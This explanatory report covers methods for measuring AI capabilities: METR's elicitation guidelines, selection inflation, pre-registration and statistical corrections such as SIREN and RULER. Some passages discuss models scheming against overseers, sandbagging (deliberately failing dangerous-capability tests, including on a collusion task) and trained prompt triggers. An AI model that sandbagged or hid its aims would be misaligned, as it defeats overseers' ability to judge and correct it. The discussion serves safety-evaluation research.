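Results on one test suite may not predict results on another, even when the suites were designed to be related. Apollo Research wrote tests of self-reasoning and theory of mind (working out what others know or believe) as an early signal of a model's ability to scheme, meaning to pursue its own aims while hiding them from its overseers. Results on these tests had limited power to predict results on Apollo's later tests of scheming. Apollo calls this a small piece of evidence and warns against broad conclusions. Still, it suggests that evaluators need a separate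 argument each time they use results on one suite to draw conclusions about another.

### METR's guidelines, step by step

The 2024 guidelines from ARC Evals are an attempt to estimate what users could reach with a moderate amount of further work, without making the evaluator do all of that work first. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best available scaffold. If there are several versions, use the one that performs best.
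2. Run it on the development set and find the most important causes of failure.
3. Sort the failures into three types, fix what can be fixed, and repeat.
4. Run the test set, read every failure, and repair those of the permitted types.
5. Check for red flags, and explain every remaining failure in a report.

The first step already allows some selection inflation, because the evaluator may choose a version by running several on the test. The guidelines also permit choosing by results on another relevant benchmark, which would avoid this.

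The three types of failure determine what happens in the later steps.

| Type | Example | On the development set | During the test run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The agent stops to wait for approval from a person who isn't there | Fix it | Fix it and rerun, repair the run and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The agent misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Make a good-faith effort to fix it | Leave it as a failure |
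| Tradeoff | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Fix it, or decide to treat it as spurious | Leave it, unless the evaluator decided to treat it as spurious |

In the first example, one sentence telling the agent that nobody will answer would help on almost any task it has to do alone. ARC Evals calls such a failure spurious because it reveals little about the model's ability. In the second, explaining the concept in the prompt would help only on tasks that involve it. In the third, an instruction to check less would fix the failure on this task but might cause mistakes on others.

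Repairs during the test break the usual rule that held-out tasks must not influence the configuration. The justification is that a fix for a spurious failure works on nearly all tasks, so it is unlikely to be fitted to the test tasks in particular. This holds only if the evaluators classify the failures correctly, and it also depends heavily on which repair they choose. Suppose an agent solves 18 of 40 test tasks (45%), and its 22 failures are 8 spurious ones, 4 tradeoffs and 10 real ones.

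- If the evaluators fix the 8 spurious failures and rerun them, and 3 succeed, the score is 52.5%.
- If they count all 8 as successes without a rerun, it is 65%.
- If they count the 4 tradeoffs as successes too, it is 75%.

The guidelines permit all three. Rerunning is the most informative option, because an agent that gets past one obstacle may fail at the next. But a rerun also gives the agent a second chance. If it would have solved 3 of those 8 tasks on an ordinary second attempt, the fix may have done nothing. Rerunning the same tasks without the fix would show whether the fix helped.

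Work on the development set ends when the evaluators have dealt with every spurious failure and every major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, they may also stop after dealing with the five most important causes. Because this rule depends on what remains wrong with the agent, dealing with the same five causes might take 5 iterations or 150. The rule also depends on how finely the evaluators divide the causes. If they count bad plans and bad reasoning as one cause, they have to deal with one more to reach five.

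Several red flags tell evaluators when to distrust the result:

- The development score is much higher than the test score, especially if the agent fails in different ways on the two sets.
- The agent often fails easy tasks, which may mean that the elicitation was poor, or sometimes solves very hard ones, which may mean that a lucky guess is enough.
- Scores on one task vary widely between runs, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10.
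- The total falls after researchers exclude or rerun some of the attempts, which ARC Evals treats as evidence that they are gaming the evaluation.

The first of these flags is hard to use with small suites, where sampling error can easily hide an 8-point inflation. Comparing the kinds of failure may reveal more. If an agent never crashes on the development tasks but often crashes on the test tasks, its scaffold probably fits only the development tasks.

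ARC Evals describes its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". When it published them, it had not carried out a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the three types behave as expected. In its collection of resources, METR says an experienced small team could hopefully complete the work within a month. It adds that the result may be too high if evaluators wrongly treat failures as spurious, or too low if they overlook failures that users could easily fix.

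### What METR did afterwards

METR later tried the classification on GPT-4o. Annotators identified the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs, and METR classified 78 of the mistakes as spurious, 68 as real and 6 as tradeoffs. It also sorted them into 17 themes. The five most common themes covered 74% of the failures, so an evaluator who stopped after those five would have left about a quarter unaddressed. The largest theme, "bad reasoning", covered 43 failures and is too broad to fix as a single fault.

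METR staff then repaired one kind of spurious mistake by hand, in which the agent suddenly jumped to an unsupported conclusion. They returned each run to the point of the mistake and sampled new actions until one avoided it. Four of the 10 failed runs then succeeded. The guidelines would have allowed METR to count all 10 as successes, which would have given the agent credit for 6 runs that still failed after the repair. Some of the 4 might have succeeded on an ordinary second attempt.

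METR did not find OpenAI's o1-preview more capable than the best public model it had tested, but said it could not confidently put an upper bound on what o1-preview could do.

METR's time-horizon measurements separate tuning from testing more strictly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes general scaffolds that METR developed on tasks outside HCAST, its main suite of software tasks. METR used no task-specific prompts or scaffolds, except for a simple prompt for the very short tasks, and it tuned that prompt on separate tasks too. It used a slightly different scaffold for o1-preview and o1, which seemed to perform poorly as agents in the usual one.

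General scaffolds could still underestimate a model, so METR (2026) compared them with the specialised Claude Code and Codex. Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in about half of the resamples of the data with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat it in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. The researcher also read failed runs on tasks where the specialised scaffolds had done much worse, and found that the scoring program had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks. Correcting those scores was reasonable, but because the researcher checked only the specialised scaffolds' failures, the corrections could only raise those scaffolds' scores.

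METR acknowledges this bias in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. After reading failed runs, METR identified seven faulty tasks, and excluding them raised the time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR calls this procedure "highly biased" because METR examined only failures. It left the main estimate unchanged and reported the higher figure as a check. Excluding the same tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by about the same proportion, 28%, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed. Counting cheating as success would have given 3 hours 50 minutes, a far smaller effect than with GPT-5.6 Sol.

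The same report gives an extreme example of selection on the test tasks. METR calculated the horizon of an imaginary agent that matches, on each task, whichever real agent did best on it. The result was about 10 hours, or more than 15 without the faulty tasks. METR used this only to estimate how long a horizon its tasks can measure, and warned that the method favors whichever agent was luckiest.

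METR set its actual upper bound by projecting the growth in OpenAI's models' time horizons forward and taking a value near the top of the plausible range, 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Because METR stated this margin for caution, readers can examine and dispute it. OpenAI also assured METR that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR warned that the projection would fail if an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing broke the trend.

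### What a tuned score can bound

A tuned score supports different claims depending on whose behaviour the evaluator wants to bound. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that a person could achieve by modifying or prompting the model. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerously the model itself might perform if something in use triggers behaviour that the evaluators never saw. For example, a model might sandbag, or deliberately do badly in tests.

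In human-bounding elicitation, a red team (people who act as attackers) stands in for the users. The bound holds if the red team is more capable than the people it represents. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more capable than the likely pool of lone terrorists. Tuning on the target is appropriate here, as long as the red team gets no better feedback than the attackers would. UK AISI likewise relates its elicitation work to the technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources of different malicious actors. Thirty revisions by one engineer might be more than an amateur would try but far fewer than an organised group would.

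Such a bound also becomes outdated as scaffolds and training methods improve. Once a model's weights are public, no red team can match the combined efforts of everyone who will ever work on it. If the developer still controls the model, it can repeat the evaluation as methods advance and respond to any dangerous improvement.

Prompt tuning gives much weaker evidence about a model that may be sandbagging, because such a model can keep failing however the prompt is revised. The developer can instead fine-tune the model on some dangerous tasks, so that training penalises deliberate failure, and then test it on other dangerous tasks. Here, training on the test tasks themselves would defeat the purpose, because it might teach the model a skill it never had. Redwood Research says that even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn to behave harmfully whenever "2024" appears in its prompt.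 Success after such training would not show that a model could have evaded a safety test without it.

Separate test tasks do not fully solve the problem either. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model sandbags only on the one task about colluding with other AI systems, and that task is in the test half, the model may still fail it on purpose because training never penalised the sandbagging. The developer could write more collusion tasks and put some in each half. But the more alike those tasks are, the harder it is to tell whether the model was hiding a skill or learned it in training.

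## What does fixing the configuration in advance add?

Held-out tasks remove selection inflation only if the team uses them as it should, and readers usually can't tell whether it did. Suppose the invented team freezes its configuration, runs it on 100 held-out tasks and solves 50. It can still raise that figure without touching the configuration:

- It can run the test twice and report the better run. If scores vary by about 4 points from run to run, the higher of two is on average about 2 points too high.
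- It can drop runs. If six of the 50 failures ended in a timeout, the team can blame the server, leave them out and report 50 of 94, or 53%.
- It can change the metric. Half credit for 16 nearly finished tasks would bring the score back to 58%.

Each of these choices might be reasonable, since some timeouts are the server's fault and partial credit can be informative. The problem is that the team makes each choice after seeing whether it raises or lowers the score. A developer who would prefer a low score on dangerous tasks can make the opposite choices.

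Pre-registration is a dated record of what a team will run and how it will analyse the results, made before those results exist. The team can still change its plan afterwards, but anyone can compare its report with the record and see, for example, that timeouts were supposed to count as failures.

### A finished configuration or a procedure

A team can register a finished configuration once development is over. The record then contains the model version, prompt, scaffold code, settings and plan for the held-out run, and only the result is unknown. Registering the configuration deals with all three problems above, but the record doesn't show how the team arrived at it or how many revisions it took.

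The alternative is to register a procedure before development starts, mainly an iteration budget, a rule for when to stop, a rule for choosing among the configurations and the number of held-out runs. The first three aren't needed to keep the held-out score unbiased, but they set how hard the team has to try. Without them, a developer that hopes to show its model can't do something dangerous could give up after three weak attempts, and no held-out set would reveal it. To prevent this, the budget needs a minimum as well as a maximum.

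A team can do both by registering the procedure first, then adding the frozen configuration to the record before the held-out run. The invented team's registration might read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | What share of our held-out tasks does the model solve in one attempt, and how much does elicitation add? |
| Work so far | We have run the starting configuration on the development tasks. Nobody has run anything on the held-out tasks. |
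| Model and tasks | The model version of 2 March, with the 100 development and 100 held-out tasks in the attached list. |
| Iteration budget | At least 20 and at most 40 iterations, including any that a program makes. |
| Stopping rule | After the 20th iteration, we stop once ten in a row have brought no new best score. |
| Selection rule | We run the three best configurations five more times each on the development tasks and freeze the one with the highest average. |
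| Held-out runs | We run the starting and frozen configurations three times each. Nobody sees a score until all six runs have finished. We report both averages. |
| Score | The share of tasks that pass every test, with no partial credit. |
| Exclusions | If the provider's server fails, we repeat the attempt once. Timeouts, crashes and cheating count as failures. |
| Deviations | We will give the date and reason for any change to this plan, and also report the score under the original plan. |

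The entries on scoring and exclusions would have kept the team at 50%. The stopping rule is cruder, because ten good revisions can fail to beat one lucky score. The minimum of 20 iterations reduces this problem.

### PREP-Eval

For AI evaluations in general, Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval* (2026), set out a procedure with six phases:

1. **Goals and objectives.** The team states the purpose of the evaluation, what it will evaluate and what would count as success.
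2. **Evaluation design.** It chooses its methods and specifies the analysis.
3. **Project plan.** It writes the plan and, in step 3.2, registers it in a repository that records the date.
4. **Data collection.** It runs pilot tests and then the full evaluation.
5. **Data analysis.** It explores the data, carries out the planned analysis and checks how robust the results are.
6. **Conclusions and review.** It writes the final report and, in step 6.4, completes the registration by explaining every departure from the plan.

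Registration therefore comes before the pilot tests. The team may change the plan after the pilots, and again after its first look at the data, as long as it documents the changes. The original plan stays on file for comparison. Carro and colleagues call deviations "completely acceptable, provided the deviations can be explained clearly". They also allow private registrations that only a review board or trusted outsiders can read, which would suit tests of dangerous abilities. Outside feedback at step 3.2 also discourages teams from registering a study they have already finished, because a reviewer may ask for changes the team can no longer make.

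The protocol suggests specifying in advance which tests a team will use to check progress and which it will use once on the final system. Its steps don't include an iteration budget or a number of held-out runs, so a team that tunes agents would have to add them. Tuning would probably fall under the pilot tests in phase 4, after registration. If so, the team would register a procedure rather than a finished configuration.

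There is little evidence yet on whether PREP-Eval changes what evaluators report. Five of its six worked examples are existing studies and the sixth is hypothetical, so they show how to fill in the forms but not what would have happened if the researchers had registered first. Other bodies have endorsed pre-registration in general, and UK AISI has said it uses pre-registration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining quality. But as Carro and colleagues point out, earlier recommendations give few details on how to do it.

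### A test on models that did not exist yet

The most direct experiment on advance commitment concerns models used as research instruments. Kosch and Feger discuss the practice of rewording a prompt until the model's output supports a hypothesis. This is a form of p-hacking, which means trying one analysis after another until a result is statistically significant. Ordinary pre-registration works because the data don't exist yet, but a released model is always available, so a researcher could try prompts in private and then register the one that gives the desired answer.

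Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way round this:

1. Settle the prompt, settings and analysis on current models.
2. Register them, along with precise criteria for which future models qualify.
3. Wait until a company releases the first qualifying model.
4. Run the registered analysis on that model.

They tried this on two questions with known answers. The first was how many of 100 scientific peer reviews an AI had written. All the reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so they took the true share to be zero. The second was on which day a person had eaten fewer calories, for each of 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days. Nothing had happened between the two days to change anyone's diet, so the second day should be lower about half the time.

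Thomas and colleagues ran 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some configurations asked the plain question, some hinted at the desired answer, and others changed the sampling settings or put ten items into one prompt. Whenever a configuration gave a false result, they checked whether it did so again on the next model that gave usable answers.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
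|---|---|---|
| What counts as a false result | At least 3% labelled as AI-written | Second day lower in at least 53% of pairs |
| Usable combinations of model and configuration | 197 | 184 |
| False results | 23 (12%) | 44 (24%) |
| False results blocked by the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| Share blocked if false results were pure luck | about 88% | about 76% |

The last row assumes that a configuration has no lasting effect, so it is no more likely than any other to give a false result on the next model. On the food diaries, the measured share is close to that, so most of these false results were probably luck. This is unsurprising with such a low threshold, since a fair coin tossed 100 times lands heads at least 53 times in about 31% of attempts. On the peer reviews, false results carried over about twice as often as expected by chance, and four of the six that carried over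 came from prompts containing ten reviews. Fixing the configuration in advance therefore removed the effect of luck, as a held-out set does, but could not remove a bias that successive models share.

The researchers also followed their own protocol, with one deviation that the paper discloses. They registered the study on 25 March 2026, and the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations had given false results on the previous model, GPT 5.4, and six of them did not do so on Grok 4.20. The deviation was that GPT 5.4 was not on the registered list of earlier models. Using GPT 5.3 instead would have given five out of five, so the change didn't make the result look better. Seven cases are too few to say much about the true rate. Even if they were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 49% to 97%.

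Someone could try to beat the protocol by registering whichever configuration gave the most extreme result on the latest model, or had given false results most often so far. Testing on the next model still blocked at least 60% of these attempts. It blocked at least half within each company's models, though some of those groups were small. The protocol didn't seem to hide real effects. The researchers resampled the diaries to create real differences of various sizes, and testing on the next model detected them about as often as repeating the measurement on the same model did.

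Using a newer model is not enough. Four of the six models released after the registration gave a false result under at least one configuration, so a researcher who was free to search could still have found a false result. The wait would have been short, with a median of about 10 days and a mean of 14.5 days.

None of this measures how much pre-registration lowers an inflated capability score. A capability evaluation studies a particular model, so testing the next model instead would answer a different question. The closest equivalent is to keep the model and register the configuration before the test tasks exist. A team could do that with monthly task releases like those Wang and colleagues used to test coding scaffolds.

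### Hashed files and single final runs

A team can also commit in advance without a registry. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) tested 3,520 rules for cutting a model's reasoning short once it has repeatedly given the same answer. They compared the rules against three sets of requirements. The strictest set allowed an accuracy loss of at most 1 point and required a reduction of at least 10% in generated text, with some reduction in at least 80% of the test settings.

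Before the evaluation, they wrote these requirements into a protocol file and recorded its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters a character. They made three commitments:

- They would not read the test problems, or results from two models reserved for confirmation, while choosing rules.
- They would not relax the requirements afterwards. If no rule met them, that would be the finding.
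- They would freeze and hash the set of rules before any test.

On the training problems, 478 rules met the strictest of the three sets of requirements. On the development problems, which the researchers used for selection, no rule met any of the three. They reported this as the result and read the test problems once.

Fixing the configuration in advance prevented changes to the success criteria after the results were known, which separate tasks could not do. The registered analysis gave each combination of model, benchmark and random seed equal weight, and the best rule within the accuracy limit saved only 0.2%. Giving each problem equal weight raised that saving to 9.13%. A team free to switch to that weighting and lower the required saving to 9% could have met both the accuracy and saving requirements and announced a success.

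A hash proves that a file hasn't changed since the hash was recorded, but it doesn't prove when that was. Mo and colleagues kept their hash in their own repository and say they didn't deposit it with a third party. Anyone who controls a repository can rewrite its history, so readers have to trust the researchers about the date. Publishing the hash or sending it to an outsider would let others verify the date without seeing the file's contents, which makes hashes useful for evaluations with secret tasks.

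Allowing only one final run is simpler still. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), strong models built scaffolds for weaker ones on four theory-of-mind benchmarks. Each builder could use 195 validation items and had to log every change. It was told that each validation run counted as a cost and that it had "only one final chance on the hidden full set". A person then ran the finished scaffold on about 3,900 items, so the builder had no chance at a second run. With GPT-5.4-mini as the weaker model, the best validation score was on average only 2.1 points above the final score.

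The rule bound each builder but did not limit which result the researchers could emphasize. The abstract reports a rise from 0.49 to 0.91, but 0.91 is the best of 57 final runs with GPT-5.4-mini, and the average was 0.76. The best scaffold probably scores about 0.91 on tasks like these, since 3,900 items leave little sampling error, but that figure overstates what someone who repeats the procedure should expect. Even the most successful builder, GPT-5.5, averaged 0.875 over six runs. Registering the average as the headline figure in advance would have prevented this overstatement.

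### Disagreement among evaluators

The research literature often recommends both pre-registration and held-out sets. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) conducted a pre-registered review of 52 papers on AI evaluation and extracted 730 recommendations. The resulting framework covers both practices, but their reporting tool mostly collects what evaluators have already published and leaves commitments made before a run to separate registration systems.

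Practitioners are less united. Evals-Consensus is an initiative to build agreement on evaluation practices, and AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes it as functionally a pre-registered protocol itself. Its 2026 survey of 121 participants used the Delphi method, in which participants answer the same questions over several rounds and can see how the group responded. Neither pre-registration nor holdouts reached consensus, though either may still have had majority support, because a Delphi survey can require more than a majority. According to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), the initiative has since published its first guidance and a public statement signed by individuals and organisations around the world.

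Experimental economists have had longer to get used to pre-registration, and they still disagree about how much a registration should cover. But a survey by Imai and colleagues found that they trust registered tests more.

### When a frozen configuration doesn't suit the next model

Registering a configuration and then running it on every new model can make a capable model look weak. In the study by Thomas and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave too few valid answers to analyse on either task under the fixed settings, and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave too few on the food diaries. One possible cause is the 512-token limit on most answers, which a model that reasons first might use up before it answers. The registration allowed the researchers to move on to the next model, but an evaluator who counted the invalid answers as failures would have reported a very low score for a model that could probably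 do the task.

Scaffolds also help some models much more than others. With the same five builders, Qian and colleagues found an average gain of 26 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 11 for the stronger Gemini-3.5-flash. On two of the four benchmarks, Gemini did slightly worse with a scaffold than without one. The builders had made those scaffolds for Gemini, so a scaffold built for a different model and then frozen might have done more harm. But a scaffold can also help other models, as the Terminal-Bench scaffold that Huang and colleagues built did for six of them without a new search.

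Registering a procedure avoids most of the problem, because each new model gets its own tuning under the same budget and rules. The team can also run the old frozen configuration as a baseline to separate improvement in the model from improvement in the elicitation. For faults that appear only in the held-out run, the team can list the permitted repairs in the registration. ARC Evals' category of spurious failures is a reasonable starting point for that list.

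### Vague plans and unread ones

Some registrations permit almost anything. Qian and colleagues told their builders to stop when "performance plateaus or further changes risk overfitting". With GPT-5.4-mini, the builders used anywhere from 2 to 15 validation runs, and all of them could say they had followed the rule. Thomas and colleagues recommend criteria precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a new model qualifies. The same standard would work for stopping rules and exclusions.

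A researcher could also register many plans privately and publish only the one that succeeded. In the food-diary test, about 27% of false results carried over to the next model. If five such configurations were independent, someone who privately registered all of them would have roughly an 80% chance that at least one carried over. Registries make this harder. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate submissions, and the Open Science Framework makes registrations public after a set period.

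A precise plan adds little if nobody compares it with the report. It could even do harm if readers trust a registered result more without reading the registration. Commissioning bodies and government institutes can make this comparison more easily than ordinary readers, especially when the tasks are secret. Hu and Tang made such a comparison themselves, reporting which of their registered hypotheses lacked clear support.

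### Too little time before a release

Carro and colleagues accept that their protocol is poorly suited to very short timelines, purely exploratory work, and routine evaluations whose methods are already standard. They think it is most valuable when the results will serve as evidence, as in an audit or a high-stakes decision. Pre-release safety tests are often both high-stakes and urgent, and outside evaluators may get only days with a model before its release.

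Evaluators can write much of the registration before they get access. An institute that tests every new model on the same suite can register its procedure once, then add only the model version and date each time. Registration also requires no waiting, unlike the protocol for research instruments. If there is time for only a few lines, they should cover the number of held-out runs, the exclusions and the scoring rule, because a team can't make those choices blind after seeing the results.

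## What can be computed from a log of iterations?

If a log holds a score for every configuration, a team can use it to count its iterations and also to estimate what a smaller search would have achieved, or how much of its best score came from luck. Some of these calculations need only the scores, while others need the result on every task.

### The expected best score after k trials

*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a curve of the best score a researcher should expect after each number of trials. Dodge and colleagues designed it for experiments that try random settings for a machine learning model. The expected best score after k trials is the average highest score among k random draws from the recorded scores.

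Suppose five trials scored 40, 44, 46, 50 and 60. With one draw, the expected score is the plain average, 48. With two draws, returning each score to the pool after drawing it, the best is 60 unless both draws miss it, so its probability is 1 − (4/5)² = 9/25. By the same reasoning, the best is 50 with probability 7/25, 46 with probability 5/25, 44 with probability 3/25 and 40 with probability 1/25. Weighting the scores by these probabilities gives 51.7. For N scores sorted from lowest (s₁) to highest (s_N), the general formula is:

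expected best of k trials = sum over i of sᵢ × [(i/N)ᵏ − ((i − 1)/N)ᵏ]

For five trials this gives 56.4, well below the best trial's score of 60, because five draws with replacement miss the top score about a third of the time. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) prove in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that for two or more trials the formula's estimate is too low on average, unless all scores are the same. Their alternative averages the best score over every group of k different trials. Among the ten possible pairs, 60 is the best score in four, 50 in three, 46 in two and 44 in one, so the estimate for two trials is 52.6.

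This version is unbiased, but for five trials it returns the highest recorded score, which is a single observation. Both versions are therefore more reliable when k is well below the number of recorded trials. In simulations based on 50 trials, Tang and colleagues found that the usual 95% confidence intervals for the expected best of 20 contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

Selection still inflates all these figures, because they are scores on the tasks that determine the winner. If each trial used 100 tasks and the errors were independent, noise would account for about 43% of the variance among the five scores, and roughly 5 points of the top score's 12-point lead over the average would be luck. To remove the inflation, the team can rescore all five configurations on held-out tasks and apply the same weights to the new scores. The development scores still determine which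 configuration wins. Suppose the held-out scores are 43, 45, 49, 48 and 55, in the same order as before.

| Trials | Expected best, with replacement | Expected best, without replacement | Held-out score of the winner, without replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| 2 | 51.7 | 52.6 | 50.7 |
| 3 | 53.9 | 55.6 | 52.3 |
| 4 | 55.3 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| 5 | 56.4 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

This takes five looks at the held-out tasks, but it doesn't inflate the result as long as nobody uses the held-out scores to choose.

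### What the curve is good for

The curve is most useful for comparing two systems, because which one is better can depend on the budget. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of a simple text classifier and a neural network. The simple classifier had the higher expected score for budgets of up to 10 trials, and the neural network did for larger budgets. Stopping after five trials would therefore probably have led to the opposite conclusion from running all 50.

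When the budgets differ, the comparison is conclusive only if the model with fewer trials wins. If a model with 5 trials beats a model with 50, giving the first model more trials would not reverse the result. A win by the model with 50 trials could be due to either the model or the extra trials.

A reader can also use the curve to estimate the effort behind a published score. For BiDAF, a question-answering model, the expected best score matched the published one only after 55 random trials, or about 18 days on a graphics processor. The original paper did not report how its researchers tuned the model, and Dodge and colleagues suspect they did it by hand, so they may have run far more or far fewer than 55 trials. Of 50 papers sampled from a 2018 conference, only 10% reported the number of trials.

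The curve always flattens towards the highest recorded score, even if the model could score higher with a better configuration, so it can't show that a model has reached its limit. For the five scores above, the formula gives 59.9 after 20 trials and never exceeds 60. Dodge and colleagues make no claims about budgets larger than the one they recorded.

### Revisions that build on one another

The formula assumes that the trials are independent random draws, so their order doesn't matter. This assumption is reasonable for a batch of prompts that a team wrote before scoring any of them, but it's wrong for most elicitation work, where each revision starts from an earlier one.

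Suppose a team scored 40, 44, 46, 50 and 60 in that order, revising the best version each time. Stopping after one trial would have given it 40, not the 48 that the expected-best curve gives for one trial. It also couldn't have drawn the 60 first, because that version was a revision of the one that scored 50. Another team might have got the same scores in reverse, starting at 60 and making its prompt steadily worse. Both teams would get the same curve, although the first has good reason to continue and the second should probably return to its first prompt. Dodge and colleagues offer the curve only for independent draws, and describe manual search as the least reproducible kind because different people make different decisions.

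When revisions are made in sequence, the whole search has to be repeated. A team with an automatic optimiser can run it ten times from the same starting prompt, record the best score so far after each iteration, and average across the runs. A team with one manual search can plot its path, but can't tell from that alone how much another search of the same length would have differed.

### SIREN and the value of a tuning procedure

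Zhang and colleagues want to know how well a tuning procedure does, as opposed to the single prompt that happened to win. If somebody tunes with budget B and then uses the result, what score should they expect on new tasks? A full answer would require many complete searches. Their method, SIREN, starts from one finished search and answers a narrower question about the candidates it produced:

1. The tuner finishes, and the team freezes a shortlist of its candidates.
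2. The team runs every candidate on a separate pool of tasks that the tuner never used.
3. It splits the pool at random into two halves. The scores on the first half determine a weight for each candidate, with higher scores getting more weight.
4. It uses those weights to average the candidates' scores on the second half.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and averages the results.
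6. It calculates a margin of error with a bootstrap, which gives each task a random weight and records how much the estimate moves, 2,000 times over.

A task can affect the estimate by changing the weights or the scores on the second half, and the bootstrap accounts for both. It uses the stored results, so nobody has to rerun the tuner.

Zhang and colleagues used a simulation to show why the number of candidates matters when two teams compare results. Every candidate was equally good, and each team reported its best score on the same 500 tasks. The first team won 48% of the time when both teams had three candidates, and 94% of the time when it had 50. With SIREN, the teams' confidence intervals always overlapped, so neither could claim a win. In a related test, an ordinary 95% interval around the best of 50 scores contained the true value only 49% of the time.

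### Tuned and default systems on MMLU-Pro

The main experiments used mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro. Two tuners, random search and the prompt-optimisation software DSPy, each tuned 11 open-weight models at four budgets, from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens, which made 176 combinations of subject, tuner, model and budget. The tuners used 100 questions per subject, and the separate pools had 1,251 questions for mathematics and 1,101 for law.

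For each combination, Zhang and colleagues asked whether the tuned system beat the default one. They checked SIREN's result, and the result of taking the best candidate's score, against a reference value based on SIREN's own weighting rule.

| Subject and tuner | Average excess of the best score over the reference | Correct verdicts from the best score | Correct verdicts from SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
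| Mathematics, random search | 3.06 points | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | 1.43 | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | 1.90 | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | 1.01 | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

The conclusion changed most often with random search. In one case, a Mistral model scored 16.3% on mathematics with its default prompt. Its best tuned candidate scored 18.9%, an apparent improvement, but SIREN's estimate for the tuned system was 15.5%, below the default prompt's score.

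However, much of this difference comes from how SIREN weights the candidates. Suppose one candidate on a shortlist of ten solves 40% of the questions and the other nine each solve 30%. With the setting used in these experiments, the best candidate gets a weight of 10.9% and each of the others 9.9%. The weighted average is 31.1%, barely above the plain average of 31.0%. SIREN therefore estimated the performance of someone who picks from the shortlist almost at random, whereas most teams would use the best candidate.

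For Mistral, Zhang and colleagues also picked the top candidate on one half of the pool and scored it on the other half. The score averaged 19.1% over ten splits, so the apparent gain from the best candidate did not disappear on questions that weren't used to choose it. When they judged each method against a target based on its own selection rule, taking the best score and using SIREN each gave the correct verdict in 165 of the 176 cases. That check resampled the same questions, so it can't show whether the winner did well because the pool happened to contain questions that suited it.

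A different setting can put nearly all the weight on the best candidate, but this makes the margin of error less reliable. If two candidates are almost tied, the winner changes from split to split. In the worst simulated case, nominal 95% intervals for a method that always picks the winner contained the true value only 89.8% of the time. With smoother weights, the figure stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

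SIREN's estimates at several budgets also form a curve, which can show whether a longer search is worthwhile. For Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics with DSPy, the default score was 24.9%. The estimate for the tuned system was 27.8% with 500,000 tokens and 29.6% with 6.5 million, so most of the estimated gain came from the first thirteenth of the budget.

An agent evaluation would have trouble using SIREN, because few agent suites have enough tasks to set aside a large separate pool. SIREN's guarantees also apply only to the frozen shortlist, not to the results of another search. To check this for one model, Zhang and colleagues repeated the whole search ten times on the law questions. The configurations those searches returned averaged 35.2%, close to SIREN's 35.0% from a single search, but the test was too small to rule out a difference of 2 or 3 points.

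### RULER and the top of a leaderboard

RULER, the method that Xu and colleagues used to estimate luck on SWE-bench Verified and 13 other benchmarks, needs only the result of each entry on each task. For the 173 entries and 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, it works as follows:

1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, with replacement, and rank all the entries on them.
2. Record how far the winner's score on this sample exceeds its score on all 500 tasks.
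3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the excess.
4. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because luck has less effect on 500 tasks than on 268.

The samples are smaller than the benchmark so that tiny gaps between the leaders, which may be due to luck, don't decide the ranking. Sampling this way gives the 0.9-point correction for SWE-bench Verified, which lowers the two tied leaders to 78.3%. The 14 corrections ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and seven exceeded 1 point.

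The same samples also show how uncertain the ranking is. The top three entries came first in 30.5%, 29.0% and 26.4% of the samples. Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in a leading group that the benchmark can't put in order. The leading group had more than one member on 12 of the 14 benchmarks.

In the split-half test on the 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the leaders' average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. In simulations modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where the true scores were known, the error fell from 1.41 points to 0.21. The correction can subtract too much when one entry is clearly the best. In an example with two models 10 points apart, the true inflation was less than 0.01 points, but RULER subtracted 0.18.

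RULER does not correct for unreported attempts behind each entry. Suppose a team privately tries 30 equally good versions of its agent, each with a true success rate of 79%, and submits the one with the highest score on the 500 tasks. If the versions' errors have a correlation of 0.75, the submitted score will be about 1.9 points too high on average, twice the correction for the whole leaderboard. The leaderboard receives only the submitted version's results, and resampling them reproduces the same high average. Xu and colleagues list selective reporting and adaptive submissions among the biases RULER leaves in place.

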